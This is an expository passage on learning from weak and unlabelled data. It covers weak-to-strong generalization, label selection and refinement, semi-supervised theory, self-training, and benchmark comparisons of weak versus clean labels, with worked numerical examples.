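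A second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, some dimmed to make them hard to read. Every student trained for 300 passes over its data.

| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. But each gain is an average of only five runs, and for most sizes the student's accuracy varied between runs by more than the gain, so the decline could be due to chance.

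### Whether the student can have a better rate

A student can be more accurate than its teacher at every dataset size and still improve at the same rate, for example if its excess error is always 20% lower. If the student improved at a faster rate, its excess error would keep shrinking relative to the teacher's as the dataset grew.

Ildiz and colleagues studied this question for linear regression with very many features. According to Oh and colleagues, they found that labels from a weak model can be better for a student than labels from a strong one, but don't improve the rate. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that the rate can improve in a related setting, where both models pass the data through fixed random transformations and train only a linear layer on top, with a penalty on large weights. The paper attributes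 the difference to the penalty and to the student's large number of features, since without the penalty Ildiz and colleagues' negative result still holds.

A penalty helps because it keeps the student from copying the teacher exactly. Early stopping can do this too. Medvedev and colleagues also worked with random transformations and assumed an unlimited supply of items labelled by the teacher. In their setting, early stopping is essential.

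In the 2026 result, the teacher also learns from data, so its own error falls at some rate as it gets more data. A list of keywords doesn't improve as the archive grows, so the result is more relevant to labels from trained models than to labels from fixed rules.

### Improvement without convergence

A classifier can become better than its labels without converging on the truth. The student that gave four reviews a 7.5 improved on its teacher, but it would still give them a 7.5 after training on another million reviews scored the same way.

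*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common training recipes have this problem. The proof assumes that a pretrained model has learned a mixture of concepts and that the new task uses the same concepts in different proportions. For example, a model may have seen some reviews that judge films as entertainment and others that judge them as art, while the engineer wants it to judge films only as art.

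The first recipe trains the student on the weak labels. In the paper's version, the student also trains on some of the original data, which has the wrong mix of concepts. Because the weak labels are biased too, no weighting of the two makes the student converge to the right function.

The second recipe, *label refinement*, shows the student some weakly labelled examples and has it relabel the items. The examples help it infer which concept applies. But if it infers the wrong concept for 10% of reviews and labels them accordingly, refining more labels leaves that share at 10%.

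Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge. It estimates how often the model confuses the concepts and reverses the effect. They call the procedure idealized and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Its convergence shows that, in their setting, the data contain enough information to find the right function and the standard methods fail to extract it.

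### All the labels or only the best

If some weak labels are more reliable than others, the engineer can discard the doubtful ones. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) do this with the *cut statistic* in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*. They use a pretrained model to find each item's 20 nearest neighbours and measure how many have a different weak label, giving closer neighbours more weight. They compare the result with what random labels would produce, then keep the fraction of items whose labels best match their neighbours' labels.

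For the special case where label errors are random within each class, they prove a bound that shows the trade-off. If the same share e of positive and negative labels is wrong, the trade-off comes down to the effective sample size, n × (1 − 2e)², as with symmetric noise. With invented figures for an archive of 100,000 labelled reviews:

| Share kept | Wrong labels | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|
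| 100% | 25% | 25,000 |
| 60% | 15% | 29,400 |
| 10% | 5% | 8,100 |

In this special case, selection changes only how much data the engineer needs. If the errors are systematic, selection can also change the standing bias, and then stricter selection works better with a larger archive. Suppose that keeping every review gives an error of 0.15 + 1/√n, while keeping the best tenth gives 0.10 + 1/√(n/10). With 1,000 reviews, keeping them all is better (18% error against 20%). With 100,000, keeping the best tenth is better (11% against 15%).

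The cut statistic improved average accuracy in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, label model and end model, and the mean gain was 3.65 points. The researchers used clean validation labels to choose what share of the data to keep, though 100 labels worked about as well as thousands. When they always kept 60% and used no clean labels, the median gain was 1.7 points.

The cut statistic can't remove clustered mistakes. If nearly every review containing "cannot recommend" is labelled "positive", and these reviews are one another's nearest neighbours, their labels mostly match their neighbours' labels, so they stay in the training set.

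Newer methods train a model to judge each label. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is right. They train it on a dataset with clean labels and apply it to others with the same format. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. All the trained students in a column were trained on the same number of examples.

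| | Qwen3, 0.6B teaching 14B | OLMo2, 1B teaching 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Student, random weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Student, most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Student, clean labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |

Both students were far better than their teachers before they saw any weak labels, so beating the teacher was easy. Matching students trained on clean labels is harder, and students trained on the trusted labels came close or did slightly better. On chess puzzles, the largest Qwen3 student solved 44.1% after training on trusted moves and 39.9% after training on the dataset's solutions. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but restored the dataset's solutions, the student solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

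Strict selection requires a lot of unlabelled data. In one test, keeping the share of wrong labels below 10% meant discarding 84% of the pool. This is practical if items cost almost nothing, and it gives the engineer a reason to collect more of them even when the training set is large enough. The trust network worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

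Lang, Huang and Li instead train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they use its own answer as the label. Otherwise they use the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar items. With GPT-2 as the teacher, this raised accuracy from ordinary training's 77.9% to 83.3% on SciQ, from 65.9% to 68.6% on BoolQ and from 72.0% to 75.1% on CosmosQA. The method needs clean labels from another dataset, and the student was still 10 to 21 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean labels.

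### Extending rules to similar items

The engineer can also spread labels to items that have none, instead of discarding labels. When a rule abstains on an item, a method called Epoxy copies the rule's vote from the nearest item on which it did vote, provided that the two are close enough in a pretrained model's representation. The complaint rule abstains on "Two hours I will never get back" but votes "negative" on "A waste of two hours I will never get back", so Epoxy can copy that vote to the first review. *Shoring up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents a later label model that also uses nearest neighbours to label more data, and estimates the rules' accuracies in finer detail.

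The accuracy of the borrowed votes depends on the distance limit. Suppose a rule is 80% accurate and the two reviews belong to the same class 90% of the time, regardless of whether the rule was right. The borrowed vote is then correct with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If the reviews match only 60% of the time, the borrowed vote is correct 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

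A larger archive helps here even though the rules stay the same, because a review without a vote tends to be closer to the nearest review with one. As the share of these pairs in the same class approaches 100%, the accuracy of borrowed votes approaches the rule's 80%. Where the rule is systematically wrong, nearby reviews without votes get the same wrong votes.

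## Semi-supervised learning: when unlabelled data helps without any rules

Epoxy can only copy votes that some rule has already cast. Semi-supervised learning uses no rules, so beyond the few clean labels, the only extra information comes from how the unlabelled reviews are distributed. For example, they may fall into two groups. Whether this improves the classifier depends on how the groups relate to the classes.

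### When only the names are missing

Suppose a program gives each review a score based on its wording. The scores of positive reviews follow a bell curve centred on +2, and those of negative reviews follow a bell curve centred on −2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. The best classifier puts the cutoff between the classes at 0 and gets 2.3% of reviews wrong.

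If the engineer knows that the scores come from two bell curves, a large unlabelled archive is enough to locate both, because no other pair adds up to the same overall distribution. But the engineer needs clean labels to tell which curve belongs to the positive reviews, since swapping the curves' names wouldn't change the archive. Each labelled review has a 2.3% chance of lying on the wrong side of the cut, and the engineer can match the curves to the classes by a majority vote of the labelled reviews.

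| Clean labels | Chance of swapping the names | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 2.3% |

Castelli and Cover proved in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples* (1995) that if unlimited unlabelled data identifies the two class distributions, the excess error falls exponentially with the number of clean labels, instead of like 1/n or 1/√n. In a 1996 paper, they also let the class proportions be unknown and again found clean labels exponentially more valuable than unlabelled items.

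With a finite archive, the position of the cut is uncertain too. In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) bound the excess error by two terms. The term for the cut is inversely proportional to the number of unlabelled items, and the term for swapped names shrinks exponentially with the number of clean labels. By their formula, if the archive in the example grows tenfold, keeping the two terms in balance takes only about one more clean label.

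Naming the groups is harder with real text. *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment with five newsgroups about computers, 3,000 unlabelled messages and ten clean labels. A careful search for the best-fitting clusters produced a classifier that was 51% accurate with the cluster names that came out of training. Renaming the clusters to fit the ten labels raised this only to 55%, whereas the right names would have raised it to 67%. The chapter suggests asking a person to name each cluster from its ten most typical words, which for one cluster begin with "jpeg", "image" and "graphics".

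### What the distribution leaves open

The bell-curve example assumes a lot. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked how far unlabelled data can reduce the need for labelled examples if we assume nothing about how the classes relate to the distribution. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the distribution, which is equivalent to unlimited unlabelled data.

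Suppose every review above some unknown score is positive and every review below it is negative. Without unlabelled data, the engineer can put the cut at the lowest score with a positive label. To get the error below ε with a chance of failure of at most δ, this takes at most

ln(1/δ) / ε

clean labels. An engineer who knows the distribution can look at the gap between the lowest positive label and the highest negative one, and put the cut where half of the reviews in the gap lie on either side. That takes at most

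ln(1/δ) / (2ε) + ln 2 / (2ε)

labels. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas give 300 and about 185. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than the second formula, so an infinite archive at most roughly halves the number of clean labels.

Their proof stretches and squeezes the scale of scores until the distribution is flat. This doesn't change the order of the reviews, so the task is as hard as before. A distribution with two obvious humps is therefore no more informative than a flat one, unless the engineer assumes that the cut lies between the humps. If the classes overlap, the number of clean labels needed grows as 1/ε² with or without unlabelled data, and the archive again reduces that number by only a constant factor.

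Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for every kind of classifier. The size of the saving varies. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* considers items described by a list of yes-or-no features, where the class is a copy of one feature. Knowing the distribution reduces the number of clean labels needed by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. If the class could be any function of the item, knowing the distribution saves no labels. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) proves that there are always distributions on which no semi-supervised method has an advantage over a method that ignores the unlabelled items.

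### Clusters that only a large archive reveals

Practical methods therefore assume a link between the distribution and the classes. They usually make the *cluster assumption*, that items in the same dense region mostly belong to the same class. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when this assumption changes the learning rate.

Their answer depends on the gap between clusters compared with the spacing of the data. If items have d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, then n items are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. With two features, 100 clean labels are about 0.1 apart and a million unlabelled items about 0.001 apart. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

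| Clusters | What reveals them | Does unlabelled data improve the rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 apart | The clean labels alone | No |
| 0.01 apart | Only the unlabelled items | Yes |
| 0.0001 apart | Neither | No |
| Overlapping by 0.01 | Only the unlabelled items | Yes |

In the second row, the advantage of unlabelled data is temporary. Once the engineer has 10,000 clean labels, the labelled items are 0.01 apart and begin to reveal the gap between clusters without the unlabelled ones. When clusters overlap, the advantage can last, because a supervised method keeps averaging across the boundary, while the unlabelled items show a jump in density there.

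The table covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as a star rating. With two features and a reasonably smooth relationship within each cluster, knowing the clusters improves the rate from n^(−0.5) to n^(−0.67). For classification the improvement can be exponential, as in the bell-curve example, but the unlabelled archive must then grow exponentially with the number of clean labels. The proof of even the smaller gain assumes far more than n^(2d) unlabelled items, which is 100 million for 100 clean labels and two features. The spacing between items also shrinks very slowly when there are many features. With ten features, a million items are still 0.25 apart, and halving that distance takes about a thousand times as many.

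Many methods put the boundary where unlabelled items are sparse, which can be a mistake even when the clusters are real. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two equally common bell curves, centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best cut is at 1, where the combined distribution is densest. When one curve is wider than the other, the sparsest point between the peaks is not the best cut, and cutting there causes about a quarter more errors in their example. Someone who knows that the classes follow bell curves can still recover them from unlabelled data in both cases, but assuming only that sparse regions separate the classes isn't enough.

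### What an unlabelled item is worth

Țifrea and colleagues measured the value of unlabelled items for two round, bell-shaped clouds of data, one per class. Let s be half the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. For s up to 1, and once there are enough clean labels to name the clouds, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

d / (s × (clean labels + s² × unlabelled items))

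An unlabelled item is therefore worth about s² clean labels, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, it is worth a quarter of a clean label when s = 0.5 and a hundredth when s = 0.1.

In this formula, one of the two terms usually dominates. If the clean-label term dominates, a supervised method has the same rate. If the unlabelled term dominates, the engineer could get the same rate by finding the clouds without labels and using the clean labels only to name each cloud. No semi-supervised method can therefore improve on the rates of both approaches at once.

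A constant-factor improvement can still matter. Țifrea and colleagues took a weighted average of a supervised classifier and a clustering-based one, using 20 clean labels and 2,000 unlabelled items. The average had a lower error than either classifier at every separation they tried, and the gain was largest at moderate separations. It also beat both on real datasets, including pairs of handwritten digits.

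### When the assumed model is wrong

Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, show how unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when its model of the data is wrong. In their invented example, a classifier predicts a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. 10% of mothers of boys and 80% of mothers of girls had no craving, and weight gain depends only on craving. The best classifier ignores weight, predicts a girl if the mother had no craving, and is wrong 15% of the time.

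Now suppose the engineer uses naive Bayes, which treats craving and weight gain as independent once the sex is known. The engineer already has the right figures for craving and estimates the others from the data.

| | From clean labels | From unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers of girls who gained less | 60% | 78% |
| Mothers of boys who gained less | 25% | 7% |
| Error of the classifier | 15% | 22% |

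The model is wrong in both columns, but the mistake does no harm with clean labels. Without labels, the model can attribute the link between craving and weight gain only to the baby's sex, so it exaggerates how strongly weight gain predicts the baby's sex. It now predicts a girl for mothers who craved chocolate but gained little weight, although 82% of them have boys.

The figures in the right-hand column match the unlabelled data almost exactly, so checking the model's fit would reveal no problem. The label model in weak supervision can fail in the same way when two rules share errors, because it too attributes any agreement to the class.

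Cozman and Cohen prove that with large samples, training maximizes an average of the fit to labelled data and the fit to unlabelled data, weighted by each kind's share of the data. If 200 reviews in an archive of a million have clean labels, those labels get a weight of 0.02%, and the classifier ends up near the limit it would reach with unlabelled data alone. Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the classifier was when trained on only the clean labels. On census records, adding up to 10,000 unlabelled items helped naive Bayes when it had 30 clean labels, but hurt it when it had many more clean labels.

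A richer model can undo this harm. In the textbook's chapter on text classification, naive Bayes trained only on clean labels averaged 93.0% accuracy over ten Reuters news topics. Allowing several clusters for the articles outside each topic, and adding unlabelled articles, raised the average to 95.9%, but only with the number of clusters that did best on the test set. When the number was chosen by cross-validation on the labelled articles, the average was 93.5%, and accuracy fell on four of the ten topics.

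Estimating a single quantity is safer than training a classifier. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) derives the best precision that labelled and unlabelled data allow, and presents a "safe" estimator that, in large samples, is never less precise than the one from clean labels alone. Suppose the engineer wants to estimate what share of the archive is positive, and the true share is about half. With 200 clean labels, the standard error is 3.5 points. The engineer can instead average an existing classifier's predictions over the whole archive, then correct the result by the average difference between label and prediction on the 200 labelled reviews. If the classifier is 90% accurate, with errors in both directions, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, the same as with 500 clean labels. A larger archive would not reduce it further, because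 the correction is still estimated from only 200 reviews.

### Self-training

Self-training, which turns a classifier's confident predictions into pseudo-labels, needs no explicit model of the distribution. The engineer trains a first classifier, the teacher, on the clean labels and keeps its predictions on unlabelled data that exceed a confidence threshold, such as 95%. A new classifier, the student, trains on both the clean labels and the pseudo-labels, then becomes the teacher for the next round.

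The classifier can reinforce its own errors. Suppose that 60% of reviews containing "slow" are positive, but the 200 clean labels include only five such reviews, and four happen to be negative. The teacher learns to associate "slow" with negative reviews and labels thousands of them "negative". The student then trains on thousands of pseudo-labels based on those five reviews. Their error is systematic, so a larger archive only adds more copies of it. The confidence threshold removes mistakes the teacher makes with low confidence, but after a round or two the teacher makes these with high confidence.

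Self-training can correct a mistake if the student has to treat similar items alike and most of the similar items have correct pseudo-labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021) made this precise in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, with an expansion condition like the one that Lang and colleagues later adapted to weak labels. If small groups of items within a class have neighbourhoods at least c times as large, with c above 3, and neighbours never belong to different classes, the student's error is at most

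2/(c − 1) × the teacher's error

With c = 5, a teacher that mislabels 12% of each class produces a student with an error of at most 6%. The bound assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a student that fits its training objective as well as possible. In the example with "slow", the condition would require most neighbours of a mislabelled review to lack the word, or at least to be labelled correctly by the teacher despite containing it.

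### Experiments with more unlabelled data

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues varied the unlabelled set while keeping the clean labels fixed. On photographs of house numbers with 1,000 clean labels, more unlabelled images generally lowered the error, but the size of the gain varied widely between methods. On small photographs of animals, they replaced a growing share of the unlabelled images with images of other things. Some methods eventually did worse than a classifier trained without any unlabelled images. The same could happen with an archive that grows by scraping the web.

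Noisy Student, published by Xie, Luong and colleagues in 2020, applied self-training at a much larger scale. Their teacher learned from the 1.3 million labelled images of ImageNet and then labelled images from a collection of 300 million. The student was at least as large as the teacher, and they trained it on distorted images while randomly disabling parts of the network, which made copying the teacher harder. Three rounds raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4%, a record at the time. In a test with a smaller network, accuracy stayed about the same when they cut the selected set of 130 million pseudo-labelled images to a sixteenth, about 8 million, and fell only when they cut further.

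Pretraining has since partly replaced semi-supervised learning. Oliver and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 4,000 clean labels had an error of 12.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.1% for the best semi-supervised method. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained image models on tasks they found difficult. Adjusting a small share of their parameters with clean labels alone often matched methods that also used the unlabelled images. Self-training still improved results when several different models produced the pseudo-labels together, which makes one model's errors less likely to reinforce themselves.

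### Adding these methods to weak supervision

Weak supervision leaves some items unlabelled because every rule abstains on them, and semi-supervised methods could use those items. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on eight benchmarks in *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision*. Earlier methods had combined semi-supervised learning with two other steps, discarding doubtful weak labels and letting the end model correct labels during training, so nobody knew which step produced the gains. Li and colleagues switched each of the three on and off separately.

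The table shows results with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the end model. The last column is for Spouse, where the task is to find married couples in news text.

| Training method | Average accuracy, six text datasets | F1 on Spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak supervision | 80.5% | 21.5 |
| Discarding and correcting labels | 84.1% | 23.6 |
| The same, plus semi-supervised learning | 84.5% | 53.1 |
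| Clean labels | 94.3% | – |

On the six datasets, discarding and correcting labels achieved 90% of the total gain without using any uncovered items. With a small neural network on top of fixed RoBERTa representations, the figure was 68%, so unlabelled items matter more to a smaller end model. They don't remove the main problem in either case, since the best method still scores ten points below training on clean labels.

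To find out why the uncovered items added so little, Li and colleagues trained on clean labels for the covered items only. This lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points compared with clean labels for all items. The covered items were enough to learn the task, and the accuracy lost under weak supervision came from wrong labels. The Spouse dataset is different because its rules cover only 26% of items, compared with 69% to 95% on the six other text datasets.

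Li and colleagues then lowered the coverage and added new tasks. When coverage was below about 35%, semi-supervised learning was consistently worth trying and improved scores by up to 16 points. But low coverage didn't always hurt performance. On film reviews, Yelp reviews and news topics, models trained with clean labels for 10–20% of the items scored within 2 points of models trained with clean labels for all of them, and semi-supervised learning brought no clear benefit.

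Where low coverage did hurt, it was mainly because the covered items were unrepresentative, not because there were too few of them. Learning from the reviews without keywords can fix that, but collecting more reviews with the same keywords wouldn't. On three tabular datasets, 20 or fewer labelling functions with semi-supervised learning did as well as all 40 without it. An engineer can measure coverage without clean labels, but Li and colleagues needed clean labels to tell which tasks low coverage harmed.

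## What a few clean labels add

An engineer can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether a set of rules tracks a review's tone or its verdict, or whether a student model has become better than its teacher. The missing information is often just a few numbers, which a small set of clean labels can be used to estimate. But the engineer could also train a classifier directly on those clean labels, and with enough of them the weak labels stop being useful.

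### The errors a student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) considers an engineer who has several sources of weak labels, called supervisors, and must choose which ones a student should learn from. The most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. For example, a student that takes length into account will learn to overrate long reviews if its supervisor does, but if the supervisor overrates reviews that quote dialogue and the student can't detect quotations, that error averages out in training. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

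The student may also be unable to represent part of the truth, which lowers its gain (the supervisor's average squared error minus the student's). For a student that fits the labels as closely as its features allow,

gain = label error the student can't represent − truth the student can't represent

with both parts measured as average squares. If the student can represent the whole truth, the second part is zero and the gain equals the misfit between student and teacher.

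### Two worlds with the same archive

Suppose each review has three independent features that are equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first, u, is +1 for long reviews, z is +1 for reviews from the week of release, and v is +1 for reviews that quote dialogue. Two supervisors score how favourable a review is, compared with the average:

supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v

The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The true score is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. Long reviews therefore tend to be favourable in world A and unfavourable in world B. The reviews, the supervisors' scores and the students' predictions are identical in both worlds.

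| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | +3 | −1 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |

In world A, supervisor 1 treats quotations correctly, and its error is 1.5u + z. The student reproduces all of that error and also misses the part of the truth that depends on v. In world B, the supervisor's error includes 2v, which adds 4 to its squared error. The student reduces this 4 to 1 because it ignores quotations.

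With weight w on supervisor 1 and 1 − w on supervisor 2, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. The correct coefficient of u in world A is ½, so the best w is 5/8. The student's error is then 2, and swapping the two weights would raise it to 3. Supervisor 1 gets the larger weight in world A, even though its own gain there is negative, because it is still the better of the two supervisors. Whether a student improves on its supervisor therefore doesn't determine how much weight that supervisor should get.

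Any method that uses only the archive has to treat both worlds alike. In at least one of them, it will be wrong at least half the time about whether training on supervisor 1 helps. Equal weights are the safest and give an error of 2.25 in either world, and a larger archive doesn't improve on that.

Li and Cai's formulas assume squared error and a linear student, meaning that training on a mixture of label sets gives the same mixture of the predictions from training on each set. Ridge regression and a linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained representation both qualify. The theory doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network, choosing new training settings for each mixture, or the usual classification losses. The obstacle is more general, since no student can use unlabelled data to distinguish two worlds that produce the same unlabelled data. But all of the paper's experiments use simulated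 data, so how often real supervisors differ in this way is an open question.

### The price of the missing information

To choose the weights in this example, the engineer needs only one more number, the average of the true score times u. It is ½ in world A and −½ in world B. If the engineer knows that these are the only two possibilities, a single clean label is enough to tell which is right. If the number could be anything, estimating it from n clean labels leaves an expected extra error of 1/n. With four labels this is 0.25, the same as with equal weights, and with 100 labels it is 0.01.

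In general, Li and Cai show that the expected extra error is at most about

variance × d / n

where the variance is that of the labels around what the engineer can already predict. The number of unresolved directions, d, is at most the number of supervisors minus one. It doesn't depend on how many features the student uses, and a pretrained representation may have thousands. In the worst case, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

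Some assumptions reduce d. With at least three supervisors and a suitable form of independence, for instance, the engineer needs to find only one unknown number to determine the best weights. But this independence is between each supervisor's errors and what students learn from the other supervisors, and the ordinary assumption that supervisors err independently doesn't guarantee it.

Checking the gains also takes relatively few labels. In a simulation, Li and Cai counted how many clean labels it took to get the sign of every gain right 90% of the time. When the question was the same for all the supervisors, about 100 labels were enough, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

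The theory also gives a rough estimate of when the engineer should stop using the supervisors. Suppose a student trained only on clean labels has to learn D effective features, so its excess error is about variance × D/n. Choosing weights for the supervisors leaves an excess error of R + variance × d/n, where R is the excess error of the best possible mixture. The two are equal at about

n = variance × (D − d) / R

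With a variance of 1, D = 100, five supervisors and R = 0.1, the threshold is 960 clean labels. Above that number, using the clean labels alone works better, because R is part of the standing bias.

### Weak labels for the features, clean labels for the answer

Weak labels can also help by providing features for a predictor trained on clean labels. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, analysed a method that first trains a model on m weak labels, then trains a second predictor on n clean labels, with the first model's learned features as an additional input.

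Suppose the error in predicting weak labels falls like 1/m^α, and the engineer collects weak labels in proportion to n^β. Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess error on the true task is then at most proportional to

1/n + 1/n^(αβ)

With the common rate α = 0.5, the result depends on how fast the weak labels grow:

| Weak labels grow like | Excess error falls like |
|---|---|
| n | 1/n^0.5 |
| n^1.5 | 1/n^0.75 |
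| n² | 1/n |

At the fastest rate, halving the excess error takes twice as many clean labels and four times as many weak ones. Ignoring constants, that rate takes a million weak labels for 1,000 clean ones. Increasing the weak labels faster than n² doesn't improve the bound's rate, because the first term remains. If the weak labels are continuous numbers instead of classes, the number of weak labels has to grow like n⁴, or a trillion for 1,000 clean ones.

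The theorem has three main conditions. First, some set of features must predict the weak labels perfectly through a linear formula, although Robinson and colleagues allow for a failure here by adding an error term. Second, those features must make the true task easy in a specific sense, called the *central condition*. Some predictor f* must satisfy

average of exp(−η × (loss of f − loss of f*)) ≤ 1

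for every alternative f and some positive constant η. An alternative may do much better than f* on a few items, but such items must be extremely rare. This is most plausible when the item and its features nearly determine the true class.

Third, any change in the features that barely affects the weak predictions must also barely affect the loss on the true task. Keyword rules can easily violate this condition. The recommendation rule votes "positive" for both "I recommend it" and "I cannot recommend it", so features that ignore "cannot" can still predict its votes perfectly, even though ignoring the word can change the predicted verdict.

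Even when all the conditions hold, Robinson and colleagues measure excess error against the best predictor that uses the best features for the weak task. If those features omit something important, a classifier can converge at the fast rate and still have a large, persistent bias.

### Training on the validation labels

Many methods for learning from weak labels also use clean ones, but only to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training on those clean labels would work better. It compared five methods on eight text datasets from the *WRENCH* benchmark, all using the same pretrained model, RoBERTa. Simply fine-tuning RoBERTa on the full validation sets, which had between 178 and 12,000 items, beat all five methods in almost every case.

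When Zhu and colleagues removed the clean validation labels, the five methods did no better than the weak labels themselves. Choosing the settings with weakly labelled validation data was no better than choosing them at random, probably because held-out weak labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, so a classifier that copies those errors gets a higher score.

Zhu and colleagues then reduced the number of clean labels. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, was more accurate than fine-tuning. With ten per class, fine-tuning a small set of added parameters was more accurate on three of the four text classification datasets. One was IMDb, where ten per class means 20 clean reviews, compared with 20,000 weakly labelled ones. Fine-tuning needed 10 to 20 labels per class to beat COSINE at classifying relations. To beat it at finding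 names in text, fine-tuning needed 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

A fairer comparison also trains the weakly supervised models on the clean labels. The simplest way is to fine-tune a model on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. This removed most of the differences between the weak supervision methods. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 sentences for finding names, using the weak labels as well improved on clean labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

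Clean labels were most useful in this second stage when they contradicted the weak ones. Accuracy was highest when about half of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels, and it fell substantially when more than 70% did. In a random sample of covered IMDb reviews, agreement would be slightly above 70%, since 74.5% of the weak labels there are right.

### Harder tasks and better rules

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the old benchmarks were too easy. They first repeated the earlier experiments and got similar results. The weak-only models in the table used the clean labels only to decide when to stop training.

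| Dataset | Clean labels | Clean only | Weak only | Weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 10 | 63.0% | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| IMDb film reviews | 100 | 86.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| TREC question types | 30 | 60.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% |
| TREC question types | 300 | 91.1% | 67.8% | 91.0% |
| ChemProt relations | 50 | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.3% |
| ChemProt relations | 500 | 70.7% | 58.3% | 73.7% |

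On TREC, increasing the number of clean labels from 30 to 300 raised the clean-only model's accuracy by 31 points, while the weak-only model stayed near 67%. Combining both kinds of label gave a large improvement with 30 clean labels and none with 300.

Zhang and colleagues define the *crossover point* as the number of clean labels at which clean-only training catches up with the better of the other two approaches. On four of six older datasets, the crossover came before 200 clean labels. For their new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, they chose tasks with more classes, classes of very unequal size or specialised subject matter. Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories, and Claude9 looks for eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service. The crossover came after more than 1,000 clean labels on Banking77 and Amazon31. Clean-only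 training never caught up on Claude9, which has only 200 clean labels to train on.

| Task | Clean labels | Clean only | Weak, then clean | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (accuracy) | 250 | 57.1% | 75.2% | 18.1 points |
| Banking77 (accuracy) | 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% | 1.6 points |
| Amazon31 (accuracy) | about 360 | 66.0% | 68.5% | 2.5 points |
| Amazon31 (accuracy) | about 5,800 | 79.0% | 79.2% | 0.2 points |
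| Claude9 (F1) | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 18.0 points |
| Claude9 (F1) | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 | 23.5 points |

Weak labels may add little even when the crossover comes late. On Amazon31, more than 130,000 weakly labelled reviews improved accuracy by at most 2.5 points at the sizes tested. On Claude9, weak labels greatly raise F1, which here weights every class equally, but accuracy is about 91% with or without them because over 90% of the sentences belong to one class.

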